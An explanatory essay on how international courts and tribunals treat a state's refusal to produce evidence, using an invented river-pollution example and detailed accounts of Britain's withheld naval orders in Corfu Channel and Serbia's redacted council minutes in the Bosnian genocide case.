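# Adverse inference from denial of access in international law

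## What an adverse inference is, and how it differs from shifting the burden of proof

An adverse inference is a court or tribunal's conclusion that evidence it never saw would have hurt the party that withheld it. Judges draw such inferences in ordinary lawsuits between companies or individuals. Disputes between states are harder, because the state accused of breaking a treaty often holds the only proof of whether it did. Its naval orders, reactor records and prison registers are kept on its own territory, where no foreign court can send an officer to fetch them. If the state refuses to hand them over or turns inspectors away, whoever judges its conduct must decide what the refusal proves. Trade panels, human rights courts and weapons inspectors have all had to do this, and the parties to an international agreement on artificial intelligence would have to do it as well.

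Scharf and Day (2012), in *The International Court of Justice's Treatment of Circumstantial Evidence and Adverse Inferences*, ask what the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, should do when only one party has access to critical evidence and refuses to produce it, for security or other reasons. In their reading, the Court drew liberal inferences of fact against the non-producing side in its first case, Corfu Channel, but declined to do so decades later in the Bosnian genocide case, under circumstances that seemed much the same. They want a more coherent approach, which is hard to find. A state that broke a treaty should always refuse if refusal has no consequences. But if refusal loses the case, a state that complied and has real military secrets must either reveal them or accept a finding it does not deserve.

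### The terms, with an invented example

Suppose two states, Upland and Lowland, share a river, and a treaty between them bans discharging mercury into it. In March, fish die in Lowland. Lowland suspects a plant just across the border that makes parts for Upland's navy, and asks for the plant's discharge log. Upland refuses, citing military secrecy.

The burden of proof determines which party loses if a fact stays unproved. Peter Tomka, a former president of the ICJ, and Proulx explain in *The Evidentiary Practice of the World Court* (2015) that a party alleging a fact before the Court normally has to prove it, as in most domestic civil cases. So Lowland must prove that the plant discharged mercury. If neither side brought any evidence, Lowland would lose.

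The standard of proof is a separate matter: it sets how strong that proof has to be. Farnelli (2022), in *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof*, finds three standards in the ICJ's case law: evidence that suffices because nobody rebuts it, a preponderance of the evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court's written rules name none of them. Under the preponderance standard, Lowland has to show that the plant is more likely than not the source.

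Lowland found mercury in water samples from below the plant but not in those from above it. This is a prima facie case, meaning evidence strong enough to succeed if the other side does not answer it. If Upland produces an expert who blames an abandoned mine on the same stretch of river, the samples may no longer be enough.

A rebuttable presumption is a rule that treats a fact as true until the other side disproves it. The treaty might provide that any mercury within ten kilometres downstream of a plant came from that plant unless the plant's home state shows otherwise. Upland would then bear the burden of proving that the mercury came from somewhere else.

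Suppose the treaty lacks that clause. The tribunal orders Upland to produce the log for March, Upland refuses again, and the tribunal concludes that the log would have recorded a mercury discharge that month. That conclusion is an adverse inference about one fact, and the tribunal weighs it along with the water samples and the expert's report.

### Why an inference leaves the burden where it was

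Van Houtte (2009), in *Adverse Inferences in International Arbitration*, classes the inference as indirect evidence, weaker than a document or a witness. A refusing party may bear the burden of production, the practical need to offer some answer, but the burden of proof stays with the claimant. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* (2026), published during the hearings in The Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar, describes the respondent's position as a tactical choice between answering the evidence and staying silent at a higher risk of losing. Myanmar had complained that The Gambia's method reversed the burden of proof. The article replies that a silent respondent tends to lose because the claimant has met its burden, not because the burden has moved. In its November judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the ICJ dealt with the burden, the standard of proof and Myanmar's non-co-operation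 under separate headings.

The difference determines the outcome when the evidence is evenly balanced. Farnelli quotes the English judge Lord Denning on the ordinary civil rule, under which the burden is met if the tribunal thinks a fact more probable than not, but the claimant fails if the probabilities are equal.

Put invented numbers on the river. Before counting the refusal, the tribunal thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the mercury came from the plant, and on that figure Lowland loses. If the refusal lifts the figure to 60, Lowland wins on a preponderance, having met its own burden. But suppose the tribunal had started at 35 per cent and the refusal lifted it only to 50. Lowland loses again, inference and all. Under the treaty with the presumption, the same 50 per cent is a win for Lowland, since Upland had to tip the scale and did not. A stricter standard widens the gap. In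 genocide cases the ICJ asks for proof that leaves it fully convinced, and 60 per cent comes nowhere near that, whereas a presumption would still decide the point against a respondent that could not disprove it. (How far a refusal should move the figure depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a refusal is from a violator than from a state that complies.)

Greenberg and Lautenschlager (2011), in *Adverse Inferences in International Arbitral Practice*, dispute the view that adverse inferences never shift the burden of proof. They distinguish inferences that only add weight to an already complete case from those that fill a gap in it. In one of their gap-filling examples, modelled on an actual award, a buyer received ten shipments of raw material. It mixed the first six with other goods and resold them before testing anything. Its tests of the last four showed quality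 far below the contract standard. The seller's own reports found no problem with any of the ten, but the seller refused to produce the documents behind those reports. The tribunal inferred that all ten shipments were substandard, including the six the buyer had never tested. Greenberg and Lautenschlager argue that in such cases the tribunal assumes the fact is true unless the refusing party proves otherwise, which shifts the burden of proof for that fact.

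Arbitrators have disagreed about whether the burden of proof can shift. A sole arbitrator wrote in 2010 that it may shift to the refusing party once the claimant has raised a presumption, while a tribunal sitting in Paris in 2004 thought that shifting it would rarely, if ever, be appropriate. Much of this disagreement is about terminology, but an evenly balanced case can show any difference in substance. If the refusing party's rebuttal leaves the arbitrators exactly undecided and they rule against that party anyway, they have applied a rebuttable presumption, whatever they called it.

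A court can also ease the claimant's burden when the other party has not refused anything. In the Diallo case of 2010, Guinea complained that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had denied one of its nationals certain procedural guarantees. As Tomka and Proulx recount, the ICJ held that a claimant generally cannot be required to prove such a negative, since the authorities can usually produce papers showing that they followed the procedure. But the Court added that missing papers do not always mean a breach, because some duties leave no written trace and records can be lost over time. The same year, in Pulp Mills, Argentina asked the Court to make Uruguay prove its mill harmless. The Court refused to shift the burden, but said Uruguay should still co-operate by providing evidence in its possession.

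### Six responses to a refusal

A body that meets a refusal can do more than draw an inference or shift a burden. In rough order of how much the refusing state stands to lose, its options are these:

1. Note the refusal. The tribunal records that Upland withheld the log, and decides on the water samples.
2. Allow freer use of circumstantial evidence. Lowland may build its case from indirect signs, such as the plant's mercury purchases or tanker traffic at night, where the tribunal would otherwise have wanted direct proof. In 1949 the ICJ gave this latitude to a state seeking to prove what another had known about events inside its own territory.
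3. Infer a specific fact. The tribunal concludes that the log would have shown a discharge in March.
4. Decide on the facts available. This is a term from trade law, for deciding on whatever information is on file when a party does not supply what the authority asked for. The tribunal might adopt Lowland's own estimate of how many tonnes entered the river. It needs no theory of what the log contained, and it can settle a whole question where an inference settles a point.
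5. Presume a breach until the state disproves it. Upland must now show that its plant was clean, and loses if the evidence is even.
6. Treat the refusal as a breach in itself. Upland has broken a duty to co-operate, whatever happened to the fish.

The ranking is imperfect, because a state with very damaging files might prefer the sixth response to the fifth. The sixth makes a finding against the refusing state certain but leaves the question of the mercury open. Judges also combine the responses. Alina Miron writes in *Fact-Finding or Just Evidence Assessment?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2021) that the European Court of Human Rights treats a government's unjustified failure to co-operate both as a violation of the European Convention and as a reason for inferences about the underlying complaint. Miron doubts that this suits disputes between states, because the human rights court is compensating for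 the inequality between a government and an individual. That objection has some force, though a state trying to find out what happened inside another's borders may know as little as an individual would.

An arbitral tribunal can also order the refusing side to pay legal costs. This option is not on the list because it does not supply the missing fact. As Greenberg and Lautenschlager point out, it is therefore little comfort to a party that lost because it lacked the document.

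### Article 49 of the ICJ's Statute

The ICJ's written powers allow it to request evidence and record a refusal, but go no further. Under Article 49 of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, the Court may call on the parties' agents to produce any document or supply any explanation, even before the hearing begins. The article ends, "Formal note shall be taken of any refusal," but sets no penalty and gives the judges no guidance on what to conclude. Article 62 of the Rules of Court lets them ask for evidence at any time. Tomka and Proulx list several cases in which the Court has used its Article 49 power, including Corfu Channel.

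The Court can request evidence but cannot compel its production. Miron notes that it usually asks questions rather than issuing orders, that it has no coercive measures to back its requests, and that a refusal is probably not unlawful in itself. Under Article 53, a claimant also cannot win simply because its opponent does not appear. The judges must first satisfy themselves that the claim is well founded in fact and law.

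Article 49 does not forbid an inference either, and the judges may weigh evidence as they see fit. In practice, by Miron's account, they have refrained from drawing one and looked for another legal or factual basis for their decisions. When states raised security concerns in two law-of-the-sea arbitrations, the tribunals compromised by having the arbitrators, or an expert they appointed, examine the sensitive material in private.

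### What arbitrators require

Arbitrators have worked out the conditions for an adverse inference in more detail than the ICJ has. Their position is similar, since they can order a party to produce a document but cannot seize it or punish the party for contempt. The International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which many arbitrators follow, allow an inference when a party fails "without satisfactory explanation" to produce a document that the tribunal ordered, or that the other side requested and the party did not object to in time. For more specific conditions, lawyers look to past awards, above all those of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal.

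The material must exist, or there must at least be good reason to think it does. The Paris tribunal of 2004 refused an inference because the requesting party could not show that the document had ever existed. The refusing party must also control the material. Arbitrators usually do not blame a party for documents that a third party holds or that were lost through no fault of its own. However, one tribunal drew an inference against a company even though its employees were ready to swear that it had lost its e-mails when it replaced its servers.

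A tribunal can draw an adverse inference only if someone has asked for the material, and van Houtte notes that one can read the Bar Association's rules as requiring an order from the tribunal. A fair tribunal will also warn the party that withheld the material of the particular inference it is considering, so that the party can rebut it by other means.

The inference has to fit the rest of the evidence and the likely contents of the document. In one Iran–United States case, a claimant asked the arbitrators to infer from Iran's failure to produce a company's share register that she owned certain shares. They declined because Iranian law did not require companies to register transfers of that type of share. A tribunal also cannot infer precise details. If a debtor withholds board minutes said to acknowledge a debt, van Houtte writes, a tribunal can infer that the debtor owed something, but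 not how much. The claimant also needs evidence of its own, since no party can win on an inference alone.

Finally, the refusing party must have no good reason for refusing. This condition matters most for states. Van Houtte lists confidentiality and political sensitivity among the objections that, if valid, make it inappropriate to presume the document was damaging. In a case that reached the Singapore High Court in 2008, arbitrators had rejected a company's plea of confidentiality and ordered it to produce technical documents. The company never produced them, but the arbitrators then accepted confidentiality as a satisfactory excuse and drew no inference. The court let the award stand. This reasoning is sound up to a point, since *Some Normative Inferences about Inferences in International Arbitration* (2025) places the strongest basis for an inference where no other reasonable explanation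 fits. But a secrecy plea always offers another explanation, and a tribunal may be unable to check it without seeing the withheld material.

Arbitrators drew an adverse inference in response to 12 of the 36 requests that Greenberg and Lautenschlager examined, and the inference decided the outcome in seven of those. For another 20 requests, the arbitrators said they could reach their conclusion without one. The requests came from 33 awards, some of which dealt with several disputed facts. The awards dated from 2004 to 2010, in cases under the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a major administrator of business arbitration.

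Requests for an adverse inference succeeded most often when they concerned specific documents. Of the 36 requests, 19 were based on missing documents, and 11 of those succeeded. Ten of the 11 concerned one or more very specific documents, and in the other, the party had clearly withheld an entire category of documents. Nine requests were based on an absent witness, and no tribunal established a fact on that ground alone.

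These figures come from awards in which a party had asked for an inference, so they cannot show how often one was available but not requested. Van Houtte suspects that arbitrators often draw inferences without saying so in the award, so the figures may also understate the effect of refusals. They also concern commercial disputes, whereas *Adverse Inferences*, an article on investment cases involving Middle Eastern states, reports that tribunals hesitate most to draw an inference when the party refusing is a sovereign state.

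## Corfu Channel, 1949: Britain withholds its naval orders

On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north from Corfu through the strait between the Greek island and Albania. The Royal Navy had swept this route for mines in 1944 and checked it again in 1945. In Albanian waters off the Bay of Saranda, the destroyer Saumarez struck a mine. The destroyer Volage took her in tow, struck another mine and lost her own bow. The explosions killed 44 sailors and injured 42. Three weeks later, against Albania's express wishes, British minesweepers searched the same waters and cut loose 22 moored mines of a German type, all recently laid.

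The two governments had been quarrelling over the strait since May, when an Albanian shore battery fired at two British cruisers. Albania then demanded that foreign ships ask permission before entering its waters. Britain replied that its warships had a right to use the strait and would return fire if fired on again. After the explosions the dispute went to the United Nations Security Council, which recommended that the two states take it to the ICJ.

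In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Albania was responsible for the explosions, and whether Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by the October voyage or the November sweep. Britain could not find out what Albania's coastguards had seen, and Albania could not obtain the orders under which the British ships had sailed. The judges inferred a great deal against Albania but nothing against Britain. Government files since read by historians show that both states were concealing information.

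### What Albania knew about the mines

Britain never withdrew its claim that Albania had laid the mines itself, but it offered no evidence for this, and Albania had no navy. Britain concentrated on the theory that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, testified that in mid-October he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers at the Yugoslav port of Sibenik. The Court required more certainty for so grave a charge. That left Britain with its fallback argument, that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

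A state's control over its waters does not by itself show that it knew of an unlawful act there, the International Court of Justice held, and does not shift the burden of proof. The state may have to give an explanation, and it cannot get away with a bare answer that it knows nothing. But exclusive control does affect how the victim may prove its case. Because a victim state often cannot obtain direct proof from inside another's borders, the Court allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence." This concession covered only the kind of evidence Britain could use. The standard of proof stayed high, since the inferences had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. (The Court later retreated from this rule in the Bosnian genocide case.)

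Britain could not lawfully have entered Albanian waters to collect the proof itself. It had defended the November sweep as a way to secure the mines before anyone removed them, but the Court unanimously held that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty. The judges reasoned that a right to gather evidence on another state's territory would in practice belong to the most powerful states. They nevertheless relied on the mines that Britain had found in the sweep.

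The Court's reasoning began with Albania's behaviour. Albania had watched the strait closely since May 1946 at the latest. It had fired on ships, insisted on permits and ordered its lookout posts to report every movement. Both sides agreed that the mines were new, so somebody had laid them during this watch. After the British sweep, Albania sent the United Nations two telegrams protesting about the British ships but not about the minefield, although a minefield laid without its consent would have been a very serious violation of its sovereignty. Albania did not warn shipping of the mines or open an inquiry, whereas Greece had appointed a commission at once. The Court thought this conduct made sense if Albania knew about the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

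The judges then asked what the lookouts could have seen. The minelayers had placed the mines in two methodical rows, the nearest about 500 metres from the coast, and must have spent at least two hours in the area. The Court appointed three naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands as experts, and two of them went to Saranda. On the night of 28 January 1949, one stood with observers at St George's Monastery, where Albania said it had kept a lookout. The other sailed past in a motor ship only 27 metres long and very low in the water, with no lights on and no moon. The observers heard the engine at 1,800 metres, first saw the ship at 670 metres, and could later follow it to about 1,900 metres. The experts called it indisputable that coastguards must have noticed the minelaying if they kept a normal watch at three named posts, had binoculars and had normal weather.

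Those conditions troubled the dissenters. Krylov (1949), in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*, pointed out that the observers had a calm, clear night, were waiting for the ship and knew when it had left port. The nearest mine had lain 2,000 metres from the monastery. Judge Zoričić added that the Court knew neither the date of the minelaying nor the weather at the time. Nobody had proved that Albania kept a lookout at Denta Point, the best placed of the three posts. Lookouts elsewhere might have seen ships pass without realising they were laying mines. Both judges also thought clumsy diplomacy by a new and inexperienced government proved very little.

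Albania's silence in November could also mean that its government worked out only after the explosions that its Yugoslav ally was to blame, and chose to protect it. To hold Albania responsible, the Court needed to show that it knew about the mines before the ships were hit. The evidence for that was the close watch and the night test, and the test came with conditions that nobody could check. "No room for reasonable doubt" looks like a generous description of the evidence the judges had. They still found Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, for failing to warn the ships, which its lookouts had reported almost two hours before the first explosion. The Court later set compensation at £843,947.

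The majority turned out to be right. *Burning Secrets of the Corfu Channel Incident* (Lalaj, 2014) draws on Albanian archives, including a message of 10 September 1946 in which the Yugoslav General Staff offered Albania's chief of staff, Mehmet Shehu, a ship and 100 mines and proposed laying some of them off Saranda. Two days after the explosions, Albania's interior minister told his Yugoslav counterpart that a British warship had hit a mine "within the zone mined by us." In 1957 Shehu, by then prime minister, told a Chinese delegation that Albania had laid the mines with the help of Yugoslav sailors, at the suggestion of the Yugoslav leader Tito. Albania's lawyers in The Hague had not known that Albania laid the mines.

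The report on the operation is missing. Lalaj dates the operation to the night of 18 September, because Shehu banned sea travel along that coast the next day. If so, the minesweepers that Kovacic saw being loaded about a month later did not lay this minefield. The Court was therefore right to rely on circumstantial evidence over Kovacic, its most dramatic witness. It was also cautious, since Albania had taken part in the minelaying and not merely watched it.

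None of this was an adverse inference as the previous section defined it. The Court relied on Albania's control of the coast and on its conduct. The judgment mentions no document that Albania refused to produce, although Britain refused to produce one. Albania called witnesses and let the experts onto its coast, but its officials were not always candid there. They said that the soldiers at the monastery slept at night, but two soldiers with rifles stopped the experts' party on the path that same evening.

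### The refusal

Albania's counterclaim about the October voyage depended on whether the voyage was an "innocent passage", meaning one that does not harm the coastal state's security. The International Court of Justice held that warships may pass through an international strait in peacetime without permission if their passage is innocent. Albania said the voyage was a political mission to intimidate it and spy on its coastal defences.

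Britain had itself filed a report in which the commander of Volage described making the most of the chance to study Albanian defences at close range. The report referred to the squadron's orders, known as XCU, short for "Exercise Corfu". In December 1948 the Court used Article 49 to ask Britain for them. Britain's agent, its official representative in the case, pleaded naval secrecy, and its naval witnesses declined to answer questions about the orders.

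The Court concluded that it could not know what the orders really said, and that it could not draw from the refusal "any conclusions differing from those to which the actual events gave rise." The four ships had kept their guns in the normal peacetime position, and none of the ships opened fire after mines crippled two of them. Britain's agent had told the Court that the orders dealt only with what to do if Albania fired first, which had not happened. The Court added that even if the orders listed Albanian gun positions, it did not follow that the ships had orders to reconnoitre them. It found, by fourteen votes to two, that the voyage had not violated Albanian sovereignty.

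The Court was sensible to rely on what the ships did, but its reliance on the British agent's description of the orders is harder to defend, because he spoke for the party withholding them. The Court had refused to let Albania answer a serious question by pleading ignorance, yet it allowed Britain to withhold the orders as secret and summarise them in its own words.

### What the orders said

*The Corfu Channel Case* (Carty, 2004) published the text of the orders from the British archives, along with the government's internal argument about whether to release it. The orders were in two documents, XCU of 5 October 1946 and XCU ONE of 13 October. XCU stated that the purpose of the voyage was "to test the Albanian reactions" to Britain's diplomatic notes by using the channel. It listed five likely gun positions, identified from air photographs, and instructed officers to disguise their preparations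 as those for a firing exercise.

The second laid out the plan. Crews would be at action stations, but the guns would stay in their normal position, and the ships would take no action unless Albania committed a hostile act. If a battery opened fire, the cruisers would bombard it using spotting aircraft from a nearby carrier, taking care not to damage civilian property. The admiral hoped to finish any retaliation within an hour. Lookouts were to keep all likely gun positions "under constant watch throughout the passage of the channel."

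That last instruction bears on the point the Court left open. It can be read as self-protection, since the captains' navy had come under fire in the same place five months earlier and they had good reason to watch the guns, or as an order to observe Albania's defences. Sir Eric Beckett, Britain's agent and the Foreign Office's legal adviser, told the Court that nothing in XCU ordered such a reconnaissance and that XCU could not have authorised anything but a peaceful passage. In Carty's view, this misled the Court about the document's probable contents.

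Beckett had put it differently in a private note to the Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin. He wrote that the orders might well give the impression that the main purpose was to see whether the Albanians would fire again, and "to give them a plastering if they did." He added, "The impression which these documents give is the truth."

### Why Britain kept them back

The lawyers had not seen the orders before the case began. When the Attorney General, Sir Hartley Shawcross, read them, he wrote to Bevin that the navy had gone out with "the deliberate intention of trailing our coats", that is, of inviting a fight. Carty dates this minute 15 October 1946, but the year must be a slip for 1948, because the ships had not yet sailed on the printed date and the minute discusses Albania's request for the orders in the court case.

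Shawcross at first favoured disclosure, because a refusal might look even more sinister than the documents. Bevin agreed to take the risk. But within two weeks Shawcross had changed his mind and told the Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, that disclosure would in all probability cost Britain its damages. He wrote of "the disagreeable necessity of suppressing evidence." The orders also showed that Britain had photographed Albanian territory from the air, which it had denied before the Security Council. In early November Shawcross complained to Attlee that only the gravity of Britain's international position could justify such conduct by lawyers.

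The plea of secrecy had some basis, since the documents contained radio frequencies, a reference to a secret intelligence report and the instruction about disguising preparations. But the Admiralty advised in January 1949 that its security objections were not strong enough to prevent disclosure to the judges alone. Officials considered blacking out the sensitive passages. Because these were very short, Beckett suggested enlarging the blanks to make the deletions look more substantial. The Admiralty saw an advantage in leaving the secret passages in, partly because they might draw attention away from the "more dangerous political passages." Carty concludes that the British team worried about losing the case and not about security.

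The officials had another objection to showing the judges the orders in private. The Solicitor General, Sir Frank Soskice, thought that with Slav judges on the bench, anything Britain disclosed would probably become public. This fear suited a government that wanted to withhold the orders, but any state may have it when the judges or inspectors come from rival countries.

On 5 January 1949, officials and lawyers met and tried to predict what the Court would infer if Britain withheld the orders. They thought the Court was unlikely to suspect a failed punitive expedition, because the ships' speed and formation did not fit one. They also expected it not to suspect espionage, since sailing past in daylight was the worst way to spy, and to believe that the security concerns were genuine. According to one entry in the notes, an hour of retaliation was excessive, but if XCU stayed secret, Britain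 could show that it had done nothing. Soskice then advised that the risk of withholding the orders was preferable to "the certain harm of disclosure."

The Lord Chancellor, Lord Jowitt, objected that the documents were material to the case and that honesty required handing them over. Attlee overruled him. Shawcross asked whether Soskice could release the orders if the Court pressed for them, and Attlee refused that too.

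### Whether the orders would have changed the result

If the Court had inferred that the orders would have hurt Britain's case, it could have correctly concluded that testing Albania was a main purpose of the voyage, that the ships carried a plan for bombarding the coast, and that they had instructions to watch its defences. Krylov, one of the two judges who voted against Britain on this question, came close to these conclusions. He inferred from a chart of the defences and the admiral's own report that the squadron had been observing the coast before the first explosion. Krylov was wrong about what Albania knew, but he was nearer the truth about the British orders than the majority.

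But the International Court of Justice already had evidence of much of this and did not hold it against Britain. In a disclosed telegram, the Admiralty asked whether the Albanians had "learnt to behave themselves", and Britain's agent admitted that the voyage was partly a test of Albania's attitude. The Court held that such a test could be lawful, because Albania had wrongly denied a right of passage and Britain was entitled to assert it. The judges also inferred that Britain had meant to show enough force to deter Albania from firing again, but still found no violation. Orders that forbade the ships to fire first would have supported Britain on this point.

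The hour of planned retaliation, the carrier aircraft and the watch on the gun positions would have been harder to explain. Shawcross thought the passage was not innocent at all. Others at the January meeting disagreed, and its notes describe the offence as "nothing more than a peccadillo" and the effect on the outcome as "anybody's guess." Even if the Court had ruled against Britain on the voyage, it could still have ruled against Albania on the mines. The Court based Albania's duty to warn on considerations of humanity and on every state's obligation not to let others use its territory to cause harm, and neither depends on why a ship is passing. Carty therefore thinks Britain's determination to win probably led it to deceive the Court unnecessarily.

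Britain's refusal was good evidence that its lawyers feared the orders would damage its case, but weaker evidence that it had broken the law. The lawyers had read the orders, but they could not be sure how the judges would interpret them. An inference only about what the orders said would have allowed for that uncertainty. If the Court had instead presumed that the voyage was unlawful, it might have condemned a passage that it would have upheld after reading the orders in full.

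Drawing no inference also had a drawback, because it let Britain benefit from refusing. British officials had weighed the likely harm to Britain from refusing against that from disclosure, and had judged correctly that refusing would do less harm. After the judgment, Beckett reported that the judges had not criticised the refusal at all.

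## The genocide cases: Serbia's blacked-out minutes and Myanmar's non-cooperation

In the Bosnian genocide case, which the ICJ decided in 2007, Serbia had blacked out parts of the minutes of the council that directed the Yugoslav army during the Bosnian war, calling them military secrets. Bosnia and Herzegovina twice asked the Court to obtain the complete minutes. The Court could have asked Serbia for them, as it had asked Britain for its naval orders, but it turned down both requests. It then found that Bosnia had not proved Serbia guilty of the genocide at Srebrenica.

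### The minutes of the Supreme Defence Council

Bosnia brought the case on 20 March 1993, during the war, under the Genocide Convention of 1948. The Convention defines genocide as killing or certain other acts committed with the intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group in whole or in part. The respondent was the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, made up of Serbia and Montenegro, the two republics that remained after the other four had left. Montenegro became independent in 2006, so by the time of the judgment the respondent was Serbia alone. The gravest crime in the case took place in July 1995, two years after Bosnia filed it, when the Bosnian Serb army captured the town of Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys.

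Formally, that army belonged to Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serbs' self-declared state. Bosnia therefore had to prove both that genocide had happened and that Belgrade was responsible for it. The obvious place to look for evidence of Belgrade's responsibility was the records of the Supreme Defence Council. Its members were the presidents of Yugoslavia, Serbia and Montenegro, and Slobodan Milošević sat on it as president of Serbia. Senior generals attended its meetings, and staff kept minutes and shorthand notes.

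In 2003 Belgrade gave these records to the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the United Nations court then trying Milošević. It asked the tribunal to keep parts of them confidential on grounds of national security, and the tribunal agreed. Its judges could read the protected passages, but the public and Bosnia's lawyers got copies with those passages blacked out. In April 2007 The New York Times reported, citing people involved in the arrangement, that Belgrade's real aim had been to keep the full record away from the ICJ. If so, Belgrade pleaded secrecy because it feared losing a lawsuit, as Britain had in Corfu Channel.

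Bosnia first asked the ICJ to call for the documents in December 2005, under Article 49, and soon narrowed its request to the blacked-out passages. The Court declined in February 2006, shortly before the hearings, but reserved the right to ask later on its own initiative. At the hearings, Serbia's representative said that the passages were military secrets under a decision of its Council of Ministers. Bosnia's deputy agent, Phon van den Biesen, replied that Serbia should not be free to comment on the edited minutes unless it produced the complete ones, and asked the Court to order this. If Serbia still withheld the passages, Bosnia argued, the Court should draw its own conclusions and shift the burden of proof to Serbia on some questions, above all whether Serbia was responsible for the acts.

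### What the Court said

The International Court of Justice addressed this in paragraphs 204 to 206 of *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007). It restated the ordinary rule on the burden of proof, described the dispute over the minutes, and gave its answer in paragraph 206. It observed that Bosnia had extensive evidence available, especially from the ICTY's records, and had made ample use of it. Sir Richard Dannatt, a British general, had drawn on some of those records when he testified for Bosnia about the links between Belgrade and the Bosnian Serb authorities. The Court then acknowledged that it had granted neither of Bosnia's requests, but added that it "has not failed to note" the suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions.

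That last remark is evasive because it leaves unclear whether the judges concluded anything from the blacked-out passages. No later finding in the judgment rests on such a conclusion. Having plenty of other evidence was a fair reason not to order more documents, but a weaker reason to draw no inference, because the minutes concerned what the leaders in Belgrade knew and decided, and the other evidence was thinnest on those points. Because the Court had never asked for the documents, there was also no refusal of which it could take formal note under Article 49.

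The judges agreed that the Srebrenica killings were genocide, but found by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not committed it. They accepted that Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serb army very important support, including pay for some of its officers, but the legal test was whether Belgrade had given instructions for the operation in which the killings took place or had exercised effective control over it. The Court found proof of neither and attributed the decision to kill to members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff.

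The vote on complicity was closer, at eleven to four. Serbia had undoubtedly aided the Bosnian Serb army, but the majority found insufficient evidence that Belgrade had kept supplying it while clearly aware that genocide was about to take place or was under way. The complete minutes could have mattered most on this point, because a record of a leadership meeting is good evidence of what the leaders had been told. The Court did hold that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide, for which awareness of a serious risk was enough. It awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian action would have stopped the killings.

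### The dissent

*Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* argued that the Court should have required Serbia to provide unedited copies of the minutes. If Serbia still refused, the Court should have let Bosnia rely more freely on inference, as it had let Britain do in 1949. Al-Khasawneh thought it reasonable to expect that the minutes would have shed light on the two central questions, intent and Serbia's responsibility. He added that a court that notes a refusal would normally respond by shifting the burden of proof or drawing inferences more freely. Judge ad hoc Ahmed Mahiou, whom Bosnia had appointed, also criticised the Court for not calling for the minutes.

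Al-Khasawneh put his two steps in a sensible order. A request from the Court would have taken little effort, and Serbia might have complied, perhaps by letting the judges read the passages in private. If Serbia had refused, the judges could have weighed its refusal of their own request. Without a request, they had only redactions that another court had approved.

Al-Khasawneh's dissent did not depend on the minutes. He found "massive and compelling evidence" of Serbia's involvement in what was already available. Much of his disagreement was about law. The majority required effective control over the operation itself, while he preferred a looser test from the ICTY's case law, overall control, for crimes that a state and an armed group commit in pursuit of a common aim. The choice of test determines how much the minutes could have proved. Records of a council financing, equipping and helping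 to run an army would come close to settling the case under overall control, but even a complete set might not settle it under effective control unless it contained something about the operation at Srebrenica.

### What can be said for the majority

Some blacked-out lines are a poor basis for reversing the burden of proof on a state's responsibility for genocide, as Bosnia asked. The request went further than an inference about one document, and the charge is so grave that the Court applies its strictest standard of proof. Serbia would have had to prove that its leaders did not direct killings by another army, and if it failed, it would have become the first state the Court had found to have committed genocide.

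A narrower inference would have faced the same limit as in arbitration, where tribunals do not infer precise details. Bosnia needed such details because it had to show that Belgrade gave instructions for a particular operation in July 1995, or at least knew in time what its officers intended. Nobody outside the council and the ICTY could say whether any of the minutes recorded this, or which ones. The Court could comfortably have inferred that the passages showed extensive military aid to the Bosnian Serbs, but it had already found from other evidence that Belgrade gave such aid.

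Serbia could also point out that the ICTY, a United Nations court, had allowed it to keep the passages confidential, which looks like the kind of explanation arbitrators accept as satisfactory. But the ICTY was protecting the documents from publication and had not ruled on whether Serbia could withhold them from the ICJ. The ICTY's own judges had also been able to read them without any apparent harm to Serbia's security.

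These points are good reasons not to reverse the burden of proof and fair reasons not to infer that Belgrade ordered the killings. They do not explain why the Court never asked for the unredacted minutes. If the majority was confident that the minutes would make no difference, it could have confirmed this by reading them, and the finding for Serbia would then have been more convincing.

### What the unsealed minutes showed

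The ICTY kept the documents confidential for years. In 2009 it convicted Florence Hartmann, a former spokesperson for its prosecutor, of contempt of court and fined her 7,000 euros for disclosing information about two confidential decisions on protecting the documents. In 2011 the tribunal unsealed some of the minutes during the trial of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff from 1993 to 1998.

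The minutes recorded large material support for the Bosnian Serb army. The council approved this help and discussed how to keep the army supplied and how to look after the Yugoslav officers serving in it. These discussions led in late 1993 to the 30th Personnel Centre, an office of the Yugoslav army that kept those officers on its payroll while they served under the Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladić. The ICJ already knew about the Centre in 2007, but the minutes added evidence that this support was the deliberate policy of the country's highest leaders, who discussed it by name and at length.

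That falls far short of proving that Belgrade directed the killings at Srebrenica. None of the unsealed minutes is known to contain an order for them or advance word of a plan to kill the prisoners. The minutes can't rule out either, because the tribunal unsealed only some of the records and leaders planning a massacre might well have avoided saying so in front of a stenographer.

The judges in Perišić's case read the unredacted minutes and still disagreed about what to conclude from them. In September 2011 the trial judges convicted him by majority and sentenced him to 27 years in prison, partly for aiding and abetting murders and other crimes at Sarajevo and Srebrenica. The charges did not include genocide. In February 2013 the appeal judges acquitted him, also by majority. They held that aiding a crime required assistance specifically directed at the crime, and that aid to an army's general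 war effort was not enough when the person giving it was far from the scene. In their reading, the council monitored and adjusted its help for a war but did not set out to support particular crimes.

The acquittal shows that judges with full access to the withheld material could accept that the support was enormous and still find no link to the crimes strong enough for a conviction. It does not prove that Belgrade was innocent. It rested on a point of law that another panel of the same appeals chamber rejected less than a year later in a case about Kosovo, and it concerned one general, whereas the ICJ had been asked about a state.

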